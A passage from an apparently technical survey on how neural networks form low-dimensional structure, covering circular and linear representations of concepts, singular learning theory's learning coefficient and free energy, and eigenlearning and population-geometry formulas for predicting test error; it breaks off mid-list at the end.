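The other waves are still there. In this example the circle holds only 37 per cent of the variance, and the participation ratio is 7.1, even though the months lie along a one-dimensional loop. Karkada and colleagues found that the statistics of real text fall off roughly exponentially with distance, which makes the slow waves more dominant. In their formula, the variance of the pair with n cycles is proportional to

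1/(1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ sets how quickly co-occurrence falls with distance, in units of half a year. If σ is 1, the formula gives the circle about 59 per cent of the variance for a large number of evenly spaced words.

For sequences that don't wrap round, such as historical years, the theory predicts an open curve with similar ripples. For places on a map, it predicts a gently curved sheet. The predicted shapes closely match word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model. The theory also predicts how accurately a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations fitted to predict some property, can recover positions from the embeddings. Halving the squared error should take about twice as many principal components for a year and four times as many for a position on a two-dimensional map. The rule agreed with measurements on historical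 years.

However, any set of representations whose similarity falls steadily with distance along a line will show such curves. A random walk also has variances proportional to 1/n², like an open sequence when σ is large. Finding a curve is therefore weak evidence that the model has a special mechanism for that concept. Interventions like the one on character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku are still needed to show that the model uses the curve.

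### Removing the months from each other's company

If co-occurrence between months creates the circle, removing it should destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues deleted all the month-to-month entries from the Wikipedia matrix, which covered a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and computed embeddings of 1,000 dimensions. The remaining months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out May, which is also a common verb.)

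The researchers attribute this to the hundreds of other words that also have a season. For example, "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. If N words are spread around the year, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, whereas deleting the relations among the 12 months changes only 144 entries. For a large enough N, the main eigenvectors therefore hardly change. As a check, the researchers built smaller matrices from the months and a few other words. Adding a handful of strongly seasonal words recovered the order of the months, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not.

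This experiment also shows how hard it is to find the cause of a representation by removing training examples. A model may still learn to represent a concept without the direct evidence for it, because the rest of the vocabulary contains the same information.

The link with large language models is still indirect. Karkada and colleagues compared the shapes, but did not retrain a large model on altered text to see whether the shape changed as predicted. Their theory gives each word one fixed vector, while a language model adjusts a word's representation to its context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" means the month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer, which the theory doesn't explain. The theory also doesn't cover hierarchies such as animal, mammal and dog.

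### Why some concepts have straight directions

Many concepts seem to correspond to a straight direction rather than a curve. In word embeddings, the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly parallel to the vector from "man" to "woman". According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent many high-level concepts as directions.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims within the linear representation hypothesis. The first is that activations are a sum of feature directions. The second, more demanding claim is that a linear probe can recover each feature from that sum. If k of m features are active at once, linear recovery needs about k² log m neurons, while the best nonlinear methods need only about k log(m/k). A concept can therefore have its own direction even if a linear probe can't read it accurately.

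Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace these directions to next-token prediction. In their model, every token is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and female, and a context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open. The model gives context x a vector f(x) and token y a vector g(y), and converts the inner products into probabilities. The log-odds of "king" against "queen" are then

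f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen))

If gender is independent of the other concepts and the context contains no information about it, the log-odds of "man" against "woman" must equal those of "king" against "queen". If this is true for every such context, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" and the difference between those for "king" and "queen" have the same component in the space spanned by those context vectors.

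Other contexts determine the gender, which makes one token in each male–female pair impossible. The model can only approach a probability of zero by making the inner product ever larger. Because the same contexts apply to every pair, gradient descent pushes the difference between the two tokens' vectors in each pair towards the same direction, which separates the two kinds of context by the widest margin. Jiang and colleagues prove this for a simplified loss with fixed context vectors. If the context vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the context vectors converges to that direction too.

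In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. The pattern was similar but much weaker in the language model LLaMA-2, where differences between token vectors were almost perpendicular for different concepts and more parallel for the same concept. The average difference between context vectors for French and Spanish sentences aligned best with the French–Spanish difference between tokens. This match between contexts and tokens is the theory's most distinctive prediction. But the predicted cosine of 1 is a limit, and gradient descent approaches such limits very slowly, so the theory is little help in predicting how much alignment a real model should have.

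### Does the architecture require straight directions?

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that directions arise because transformers read information linearly. The last layer computes scores by matrix multiplication, and attention also uses matrices to move information between positions. If such a matrix can read a feature in every context, the feature must occupy the same subspace each time.

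To test this, they trained transformers on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear network in place of the usual last layer. In one run, the model reached about 95 per cent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In other runs, where the embeddings formed circular waves, the probe succeeded. They also compared LLaMA3-8B's vectors for class names with its vectors for indirect descriptions. The vector for "France", for example, should resemble the one for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four datasets, the vector for a class name resembled those for descriptions of its own class more than those for descriptions of other classes in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads.

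The division experiment shows that a network can succeed without linearly readable features. But it isn't evidence for this account over Jiang and colleagues', because their theory also assumes a linear last layer. The theorem assumes that a linear layer can already read the features, so it can't predict which features will be readable.

### Solving for alignment during training

*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) calculates how the alignment of a concept changes throughout training, using two concepts such as shape and colour. Let u(red) be the difference between the average representations of red squares and red circles, and u(blue) the same difference for blue ones. The alignment of shape, α, is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors.

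The representation has a shape part S, which is the same for both colours, and an interaction part SC, which changes sign with the colour. Up to a constant factor, u(red) is S + SC and u(blue) is S − SC. If the two parts are perpendicular,

α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν)

where ν is the squared length of SC divided by that of S. Without any interaction, the directions are exactly parallel.

The alignment also determines how well a linear probe for shape, trained only on red objects, works on blue ones. If the probe's scores are roughly normal, its error rate is about Φ(−rα), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and r measures how well separated the blue shapes are. For r = 2, the error is 2 per cent if α = 1, 16 per cent if α = 0.5, and 50 per cent if α = 0.

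For a linear network with one hidden layer, Yang and colleagues solve the full path of α under two main assumptions. The last layer is always at its best value for the current features, and the data treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. The final alignment is

α(final) = (1 − √(νₓν_y))/(1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y are the values of ν for the inputs and the target outputs. If the inputs have no alignment (νₓ = 1) and the targets have strong alignment (ν_y = 0.04, so α = 0.92), the network ends at α = 0.67. With more layers the targets gain influence, and nine hidden layers give 0.90.

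Small starting weights can temporarily produce much better alignment. As in greedy learning, the stronger shape part grows first, and α gets close to 1 before the interaction part catches up. This period lengthens without limit as the starting weights shrink, so someone who stops training early might conclude that the alignment is permanent. Jiang and colleagues' theory predicts that alignment steadily approaches perfection, whereas this one predicts that it rises and then falls to a level that the data determine.

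Experiments with small residual networks on images of coloured shapes supported the main trends. Smaller starting weights gave higher peak alignment, and deeper networks ended with higher alignment. The theory also predicts that in very wide networks with one hidden layer, a ReLU or similar function can't increase positive alignment and usually reduces it. Yang and colleagues tested this on open models by replacing the nonlinear function in one block with the identity and measuring the activations just after it. In DINOv3, an image model, alignment rose or stayed the same in every layer. In Gemma 4 E2B, a language model, it rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tested, such as English against Spanish. Probes generalised at least as well as before for 17 of the 18, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

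Other accounts don't make this specific prediction, and it held in models far outside the theorem's assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover GELU, the activation function the researchers removed. The test used already trained models, so it doesn't show whether alignment in language models rises and falls during training.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experiments consistently find stronger linear representations in a model's middle layers than at its end. The accounts above don't fit this finding well. The theory of Jiang and colleagues applies to the final layer. In the deep linear network of Yang and colleagues, alignment changes steadily from its level in the inputs to that in the last hidden layer, without a peak in the middle.

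### Which concepts become readable?

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* proposes a rule for which concepts get a readable direction when a model has limited capacity. It assumes a fixed list of possible interactions between input variables, and a layer too narrow to keep them all. Cross-entropy then favours interactions that are both common in the data and useful for predicting the next token. When the interactions are uncorrelated, each one's priority is how common it is multiplied by how useful it is.

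For example, suppose there is room for two interactions out of three, with these values.

| Interaction | Commonness | Usefulness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

The layer should keep B and C, even though A is the most common. A rule based on frequency alone would keep A and C. The product resembles the initial growth rate in a two-layer linear network, which depends on an input direction's variance times its true weight.

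When interactions are correlated, the rule applies to a whole subspace, and there may be no fact about which named concept the model has kept. The paper reports that the directions selected by the theory were the most readable in synthetic tasks, small transformers and pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the best for steering the model's behaviour. For natural text, usefulness is hard to measure because it depends on what else the model has already learned.

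*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) argues that linear probes can read a category from a model's representations because its members occur in similar contexts. In "traveled to Jordan", for example, the context makes many other place names likely too. If place names generally occur in similar contexts, accurate prediction gives them similar vectors. The evidence that a word is a place then varies along one shared direction, which a linear probe can find. If so, probes should do worse for categories whose members appear in very different contexts, even if each member is frequent.

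Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how frequency in real training data affects the way models represent factual relations, such as countries and their capitals. They tested whether a single linear map could turn the model's representation of the subject into the object. Such maps worked consistently once a relation's subjects and objects occurred together often enough in the training text, regardless of when in training this happened. The thresholds were about 1,100 co-occurrences for GPT-J, 2,000 for OLMo-7B and 4,400 for OLMo-1B. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear maps.

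Merullo and colleagues could also use the quality of a model's linear maps to estimate how often it had seen particular terms, even for a model trained on different data. But frequency alone can't explain the thresholds, since the smaller OLMo model needed more than twice as many examples as the larger one. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* also notes that nobody has shown the relationship between frequency and map quality to be causal. Frequent relations may be simpler or occur in more varied sentences.

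Researchers could test this by adding invented facts to the training text of a small language model. They could independently vary how often the subject and object of each fact occur together and how much knowing the fact helps to predict other text. If frequency is the cause, equally frequent relations should become linear at about the same time. If the product rule is right, a rare but useful relation should become linear before a common one that predicts little, and the researchers could calculate the order in which relations become linear before training began.

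## Can singular learning theory explain which structure forms?

Most of the explanations so far follow the path of gradient descent. Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, starts from the shape of the loss instead. It measures how many nearby weight settings perform almost as well as a given solution, and shows that Bayesian learning tends to favour solutions with many of them. If gradient descent has a similar tendency, the theory might explain why simple structure forms in so many different networks.

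### Why counting weights fails

Different weights can produce the same function. If we double every weight into a ReLU neuron and halve every weight out of it, the network's output doesn't change. A two-layer linear network allows more of these changes, because we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ for any invertible matrix A. With three hidden neurons, A has nine entries, so the weights can move in nine directions without changing the output.

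Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by its number of parameters, d. This works for regular models, in which each function has only one parameter setting and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Models that break either condition, including neural networks, are called singular.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, show that the parameter count can fail in a model with only three parameters. The model is a mixture of two bell curves with unknown means and an unknown mixing weight. They calculated its evidence, which is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all parameter settings. As the number of examples n grows, twice the logarithm of the evidence (relative to the true distribution) should fall by d = 3 for each unit of log n. It fell by 2.98 when the data came from two separate curves, but by only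 1.62 when they came from a single curve, for which singular learning theory predicts 1.5. With a single curve, the two means can coincide, and then the mixing weight has no effect. The effective number of parameters therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

### The learning coefficient

Let K(w) be the amount by which the loss at weights w exceeds its minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings for which K is below a small tolerance ε. Watanabe showed that as ε shrinks,

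V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m, its multiplicity, is a whole number. A smaller λ means that more weight settings remain as the tolerance tightens.

In a regular model with two parameters, K might be w₁² + w₂². The near-optimal settings form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. With d parameters, λ is d/2.

Now take a linear network with one neuron per layer, which outputs w₂w₁x, and suppose that the correct output is always zero. The loss is proportional to (w₁w₂)², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. The near-optimal settings form a cross, bounded by |w₁w₂| = √ε. If both weights lie between −1 and 1, its area is

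V(ε) = 4√ε·(1 + ½ log(1/ε))

so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. The share of the square that is near-optimal is much larger than in the regular model.

| Tolerance ε | Regular, w₁² + w₂² | Singular, (w₁w₂)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 33% |
| 0.0001 | 0.008% | 5.6% |

When the loss is a product of powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, λ is one divided by the largest power, here 1/4. A theorem from algebraic geometry guarantees that a change of variables can give any analytic loss (one with a power series) this form locally, although the change adds a correction to the formula for λ.

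*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the same definition to the neighbourhood of one trained solution. The paper proves that this local learning coefficient stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of variables. Such a change can alter curvature. For example, rescaling the weights of a ReLU neuron can raise or lower the curvature without changing the function the network computes.

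### Low rank and test error

Reduced-rank regression is the statistical name for fitting a two-layer linear network. With six inputs, six hidden neurons and six outputs, the network has 72 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 36. Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 18 if the true matrix has full rank, 17 if it has rank three and 13.5 if it is zero. The full-rank value is 18 because the invertible matrix A accounts for 36 free directions, which leaves 36 constrained ones. At lower rank, the unused hidden neurons add more free directions.

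The coefficient also determines how well Bayesian learning generalises. A Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighting each by its posterior probability (its probability given the data), rather than choosing one setting. Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, measures the error on new examples as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the averaged prediction, and gives its expected value as λ/n to leading order.

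He tested this with 500 examples from a rank-three target with six inputs and six outputs.

| Hidden neurons | λ | Half the weights | Predicted error, λ/n | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 | 18 | 0.027 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 15 | 24 | 0.030 | 0.031 |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 0.032 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 17 | 36 | 0.034 | 0.035 |

Doubling the number of weights raised the error by less than a quarter. A prediction based on the parameter count would have given an error of 0.072 for the largest network, twice the measured value.

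The formula assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the test distribution and that some setting of the weights reproduces this distribution exactly. The weights must also lie in a bounded region, and the log-likelihood ratio between the true distribution and the model must be analytic in the weights. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether real data meet a related condition of the theory.

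These predictions also require the true rank. Drton and Plummer point out that this is circular, since λ depends on the distribution we are trying to learn, and that we can't simply substitute an estimate because λ changes discontinuously. Adding slight noise to a rank-three matrix gives it full rank and raises λ from 17 to 18, even though the function has hardly changed. Exact values of λ are rare for nonlinear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) provides only upper bounds at singular points, where an earlier formula can be far from the known values.

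### Loss against complexity

The free energy is minus the logarithm of the evidence. For a region of weight space whose best solution has loss L and coefficient λ, it is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy contains most of the posterior probability. Suppose solution A has loss 0.02 and λ = 20, while solution B has loss 0.01 and λ = 100.

| Examples | F for A | F for B |
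|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 384 | 1,021 |
| 91,000 | 2,048 | 2,052 |
| 200,000 | 4,244 | 3,221 |

The posterior favours A until about 91,000 examples, and then B. The ratio of their probabilities is the exponential of the difference in F, so the switch is abrupt. Within about 1,000 examples, the odds go from 100 to 1 in favour of A to 100 to 1 in favour of B. Such a switch is called a phase transition, by analogy with physics.

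The posterior does not always favour the solution that generalises best. By the same theory, the expected loss on new examples is about 0.02 + 20/n within A's region and 0.01 + 100/n within B's. B therefore predicts better beyond 8,000 examples, but the posterior continues to favour A for another 83,000. Watanabe notes more generally that minimising the free energy need not minimise the generalisation error.

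### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tests the free-energy formula on the small network that Elhage and colleagues used to demonstrate superposition. In its version, the network compresses six features into two dimensions, and only one feature is active at a time. The paper proves that several arrangements in which the feature directions form a regular polygon are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero.

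A pentagon represents five of the six features, with a loss of 0.069 and a coefficient of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.048 and a coefficient of 8.5. The coefficients differ by 1.5 because three parameters, the sixth feature's two weights and its bias, are free in the pentagon but fixed in the hexagon.

The formula predicts that the posterior switches from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior, the switch happened between 600 and 700. This is a precise test with a known answer, but the formula is only reliable for large samples, and the researchers warn against reading much into the results below 400 examples.

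They then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting it near a square to make the transitions easier to see. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known critical points, then dropped suddenly from one to the next. The estimated coefficient rose at each drop, and the overall pattern looks much like greedy low-rank learning.

But Chen and colleagues never observed SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though the posterior favours the hexagon at that sample size. They suggest that a barrier in the loss may make the move unlikely. Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis therefore predicts only that whenever training moves between two solutions, the posterior makes the same switch at some sample size. Their analysis supported this for most of the transitions they saw and was inconclusive for two.

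### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate λ for a large network directly, so Lau and colleagues estimate it from how much the loss rises when the weights are disturbed. They start at the trained weights w* and take a random walk. Each step follows the gradient downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards w*. The estimate is

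λ(estimated) = (n / log n) × (average loss along the walk − loss at w*)

A quadratic loss illustrates why this works. The noise is scaled so that each curved direction adds log n/(2n) to the average loss, however steep it is. Multiplying by n/log n then makes each curved direction count as 1/2 and each flat direction as zero.

The learning coefficient estimates were close to the theoretical values on randomly generated deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. A different estimator, in *Learning under Singularity* (2024), gave 6.33 for a small linear network whose exact coefficient is 6, compared with 10.5 for half its number of weights.

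The method is sensitive to its settings. If the steps are too large, the estimate can be too high or the walk can diverge. If they are too small or too few, the walk doesn't explore enough and the estimate is too low. The estimate can also be negative if the walk finds weights with a lower loss than w*. A stronger pull prevents this, but too strong a pull hides the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates only between similar models measured with the same settings.

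Researchers estimated the learning coefficient for ResNet18, an image network with about 11 million parameters, trained on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, although most runs reached a training loss of about zero. The estimate therefore reflects a difference that training loss doesn't. However, the researchers changed the optimiser's settings rather than the coefficient itself, so the experiment doesn't show that the lower coefficient caused the higher accuracy.

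The sampling problem is worse in language models. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that with the usual pull, the walk moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. If the pull is strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflects only the pull. Published coefficients for models of this size may therefore describe a much wider region than the word "local" implies.

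### From small transformers to billions of parameters

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked the estimated coefficient in small transformers and found that it marks separate stages of training. Researchers can use it, for example, to detect when a model develops in-context learning, the ability to use patterns from earlier in a text. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the evidence for such stages as preliminary and mostly from small networks.

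Researchers can use compression to check estimates of the coefficient λ in larger models, where its true value is unknown. Specifying a solution to within a tolerance ε takes about λ log₂(1/ε) bits, so a network with a lower λ should still perform well when its weights are rounded more coarsely. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), using open language models from the Pythia family with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many points in training, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5.

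Models with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding. The relationship was close to linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison. But both quantities rose during training, and any two steadily rising quantities are strongly correlated, so the fit is weaker evidence than the R² suggests. The researchers also left some checkpoints out of the fits and acknowledge that their estimates probably differ from the true coefficients. A better test would compare models with the same loss and amount of training but different coefficients.

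Baker and colleagues (2025) introduced susceptibilities, which give more detail than a single number. Susceptibilities measure how the sampled behaviour of one part of a network, such as an attention head, responds to a small change in the data, for example adding slightly more computer code to the training text. Researchers can then group tokens that affect the parts of the network in similar ways.

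*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable groups in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The groups remained coherent when measured with models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. About half (50.8 per cent) matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that breaks activations into features. This agreement is good evidence that the groups are real, but both methods analyse a network after training.

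Ji and colleagues report that by 2026 researchers had applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores other models' answers.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The theory's exact results concern the Bayesian posterior, but networks are trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which follows one path and stops. Hoogland (2025) acknowledges this gap in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk arguing that alignment needs a theory connecting data to structure and behaviour. He treats SGD as if it were Bayesian learning, derives predictions and checks whether they hold in real networks.

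Such predictions can fail, as the toy model shows, and linear networks show why the optimiser matters. In a linear network with six whitened inputs, six outputs and noise of variance 1, adding a second hidden neuron raises λ from 5.5 to 10. If the second direction in the target has strength s, learning it lowers the loss by s²/2. By the free-energy formula, the extra neuron is worthwhile after about 190 examples if s is 0.5, and after about 1,000 if s is 0.25. Stronger directions therefore become worthwhile with fewer examples, and gradient descent from small weights also learns them earlier in training.

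Yet a network with the same architecture, trained on the same data with simplified Muon, finishes learning the weakest directions first. The free energy can't account for this difference, because its formula doesn't include the optimiser. Researchers would have to establish the link between the posterior and training separately for each optimiser. The theory could still be right about which solutions are stable or common, even where it is wrong about the order in which training reaches them.

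### Simple for whom?

Skalse (2023) objected that a bias toward low coefficients doesn't explain why networks learn simple functions. A low coefficient means that a function is easy for a particular network to represent, and the function could still be bad. It would then be circular to say that the network tends to learn functions that are easy for it to represent.

Lau and colleagues accept the logical point and illustrate it with a model that has one weight between 0 and 1:

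f(x) = w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x)

Here f₁ returns its input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. Because w⁸ is tiny when w is near zero (0.004 even at w = 0.5), many weights give almost exactly the lookup table. The lookup table's coefficient is 1/16, compared with 1/2 for the simple function f₁, so this model is biased towards the lookup table.

They reply that the example is artificial. The weights of a real network act more like the source code of a program than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so the coefficient may be closely related to simplicity in a more general sense. Reduced-rank regression fits this idea, since matrices of lower rank are simpler by most standards and have lower coefficients. But this link remains a conjecture for neural networks in general, and without it the theory can't explain why the functions that are easy to represent should also generalise.

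### Complexity without content

The local coefficient measures how complex a solution is, and even a perfect measurement of it wouldn't show what the solution computes. For example, every solution in the two-weight model described earlier has a local coefficient of 1/2, so the coefficient can't distinguish (0.5, 0.5) from (1.5, −0.5), even though they behave differently on new inputs.

Ji and colleagues looked for a link between complexity and computation in Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter model. They first used interventions to identify the circuit, or set of components, that predicts the next closing bracket in a nested sequence. The model predicts this bracket correctly only 59.5 per cent of the time. They then measured the shape of the loss for each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 points in training.

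When the total curvature of a component changed, the effect of removing it tended to change too, with a median rank correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so curvature was better at showing when something changed than which component was responsible. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient, was more specific to individual components but didn't track the growth of a component already in the circuit. The researchers needed the interventions to find out what the circuit computed.

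The coefficient can be more useful once researchers know the possible computations. *Patterning* (2026) describes a bracket-matching task that a small network can solve with either of two algorithms. The researchers could select which one the network learned by changing the training data to alter the algorithms' coefficients. In a small language model, they used susceptibilities to choose which data to emphasise. This let them speed up or delay the formation of an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns in text. Both methods assume that SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours. The bracket experiment also required the researchers to know both algorithms in advance, because the coefficient can only rank solutions that have already been identified.

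## How well does low-dimensional structure predict test error?

Singular learning theory gives exact test errors only for Bayesian learning, but other methods predict test error from structure more directly. If we know how a network represents its inputs, we can calculate how well a simple predictor built on that representation will do on new examples. We can also guarantee that a trained network's test error is below some limit if we can compress the network. Researchers have also measured the dimension of many trained networks and checked whether it correlates with test error.

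The calculations are the most accurate of the three. They show that test error depends less on the number of dimensions than on whether those dimensions are the ones needed for the task.

### A formula for kernel regression

A lazy network behaves like regression with a fixed kernel. We can break any kernel into eigenfunctions φᵢ, which are uncorrelated patterns over the inputs, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ. The kernel fits patterns with larger eigenvalues more readily. We can write the target as a sum of the same patterns with coefficients vᵢ, so vᵢ² is the target's power in pattern i.

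Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, use these quantities to calculate the expected test error. The first step is to find the number κ that solves

n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ

where n is the number of training examples and δ is the ridge, a penalty on large coefficients. With no ridge, the predictor fits the training data exactly. Each pattern then has a learnability

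Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ)

which is the fraction of the pattern that the predictor recovers on average. The expected squared error on new examples is

E = n/(n − Σᵢ Lᵢ²) × (Σᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + ε²)

where ε² is the variance of any noise in the answers. The bracket contains the part of the target that the predictor misses, plus the noise. The factor in front is always above 1 and accounts for errors that come from the particular training examples drawn.

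Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove a conservation law: with no ridge, the learnabilities add up to exactly n, the number of training examples. Each example therefore adds one unit of learnability, and the eigenvalues determine how the kernel divides the total among the patterns. The error formula is less rigorous, because it depends on the assumption that independent Gaussian variables can replace the eigenfunctions without changing the result.

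Suppose we fit a target spread over 10 patterns, using 50 noiseless examples and no ridge penalty. One kernel has an eigenvalue of 1 for 10 patterns and 0.001 for 1,000 others. Another has the same eigenvalue for all 1,010. We measure error as a fraction of the target's power, so always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

| Kernel | Where the target lies | Learnability of its patterns | Test error |
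|---|---|---|---|
| 10 strong, 1,000 weak | The 10 strong patterns | 0.977 | 0.0007 |
| 1,010 equal | Any 10 patterns | 0.050 | 0.95 |
| 10 strong, 1,000 weak | 10 of the weak patterns | 0.040 | 1.19 |

In the first row κ is 0.0239, and the strong patterns receive 9.8 of the 50 units of learnability, which is enough to learn them almost completely. The other 40 units are spread so thinly over the weak patterns that they do little harm.

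The third row uses the same kernel, so the participation ratio of its eigenvalues is still 12.1, but the error is about 1,700 times as large. This error is larger than that of always predicting zero, because the predictor fits the weak patterns as if they were strong ones. A low-dimensional representation therefore helps only if the target lies in its main directions.

Adding noise with a tenth of the target's power to the training answers raises the error in the first row from 0.0007 to about 0.03, even when we measure it against noiseless answers. Nearly all of that error comes from fitting the noise.

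### How far the formula reaches

Simon, Dickens and colleagues compared the formula's predictions with the measured errors of networks with four hidden layers of 500 neurons each. The predictions matched well on tasks that included artificial functions and pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one experiment they varied the width, and agreement was still good with 20 neurons per layer. For the image tasks, they estimated the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients from a large sample of training data. We can therefore predict the error before training the network, but only if we already have many labelled examples.

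The same formula explains why networks stopped after a given number of training steps often reach about the same test error whatever the size of their training set, as long as they haven't yet fitted the data. Stopping early has much the same effect as a ridge, with n/δ corresponding to training time. Early on, the ridge term dominates the equation for κ, so κ is about δ/n and depends only on training time. Later, the number of examples determines κ, and further training makes little difference. Kernel regression on MNIST reproduced the pattern seen in residual networks on CIFAR-10.

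The formula also identifies tasks that a lazy network can't realistically learn. Suppose an input has 21 coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the answer is their product. This target is one-dimensional in the sense that it is a single pattern, but a kernel that treats all input directions alike gives at least as much learnability to about a million other patterns. By the conservation law, the network therefore needs at least 524,000 examples to reduce the error to a quarter of the target's power.

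A rich network may do much better than its starting kernel. Putting the eigenvalues of the kernel measured after training into the formula would violate the formula's assumption that the examples were drawn independently of the kernel, because the network learned its features from those examples.

### Four properties of a representation

*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung, 2024) derives a similar formula for classification. It assumes that a few hidden variables, such as an object's position and size, determine each input. Each task divides the possible values of these variables into two groups with a flat boundary. A simple readout learns the task from the activations of a population of neurons. The readout's weights are the average of the activation vectors over p training examples, with a plus sign for one group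 and a minus sign for the other.

Averaged over all such tasks, the error rate is

(1/π) × arctan √(π/(2p·c²·PR) + 1/f + 1/s − 1)

The formula depends on four properties of the activations, and increasing any one of them while holding the others fixed lowers the error:

- c is the total correlation between the activations and the hidden variables.
- PR is the participation ratio of the activations.
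- f is at its maximum of 1 when each hidden variable has its own perpendicular direction and all the directions have equal variance.
- s is large when noise avoids the directions that represent the hidden variables.

The term with c and the participation ratio (PR) shrinks to zero as the number of examples grows, so PR matters most when there are few examples. The remaining error depends only on f and s.

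For example, suppose ten hidden variables each vary along their own direction, with variance 1. We can add noise of variance 0.25 along either those ten directions or ten others.

| | No noise | Noise in other directions | Noise in the same directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 10 | 14.7 | 10 |
| Error with 10 examples | 28.6% | 29.0% | 32.6% |
| Error with 1,000 examples | 4.0% | 4.1% | 15.4% |
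| Error with unlimited examples | 0% | 0% | 14.8% |

The first and third representations have the same participation ratio, but with 1,000 examples, one produces nearly four times as many errors as the other. The second has a higher participation ratio than the first but almost the same error.

Wakhloo and colleagues derived the formula for Gaussian activations, then tested it on non-Gaussian ones. In one test, they passed hidden variables through a random network and trained a second network on 500 tasks defined by those variables. The predicted errors on new tasks were close to the measured ones at each layer of both networks. In the trained network, every ReLU layer sharply raised the participation ratio and lowered the correlation, and every linear layer did the reverse. The error hardly changed between ReLU and linear layers, so the participation ratio alone was a poor guide to performance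 in this network.

They also used recordings from two macaques that had viewed images of 64 objects. The tasks included telling chairs on the left of the screen from chairs on the right. The formula accurately predicted the readout's errors from activity in two areas of the visual cortex, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Readouts from IT made fewer errors than readouts from V4. IT's activity was also higher-dimensional and more strongly correlated with the hidden variables, and much less of its noise lay along the directions that represent them.

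The best dimension for a representation depends on the amount of data. With few examples, the optimal representation gives most of its variance to the hidden variables that matter to most tasks, so its dimension is low. With more examples, it can also represent less important variables, so its dimension rises. We should therefore not expect either lower- or higher-dimensional representations to generalise better as a general rule.

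### From compression to a guarantee

Both formulas predict the average error under specific assumptions about the data. A generalisation bound instead guarantees, with high probability, that the error on new examples will not exceed some limit. Low-dimensional structure can lower this limit because it can give the network a short description, and a network with a short description can't have memorised much.

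The simplest argument has four steps.

1. Before looking at the training data, choose a code that describes possible networks in bits, such that no complete description is the beginning of another.
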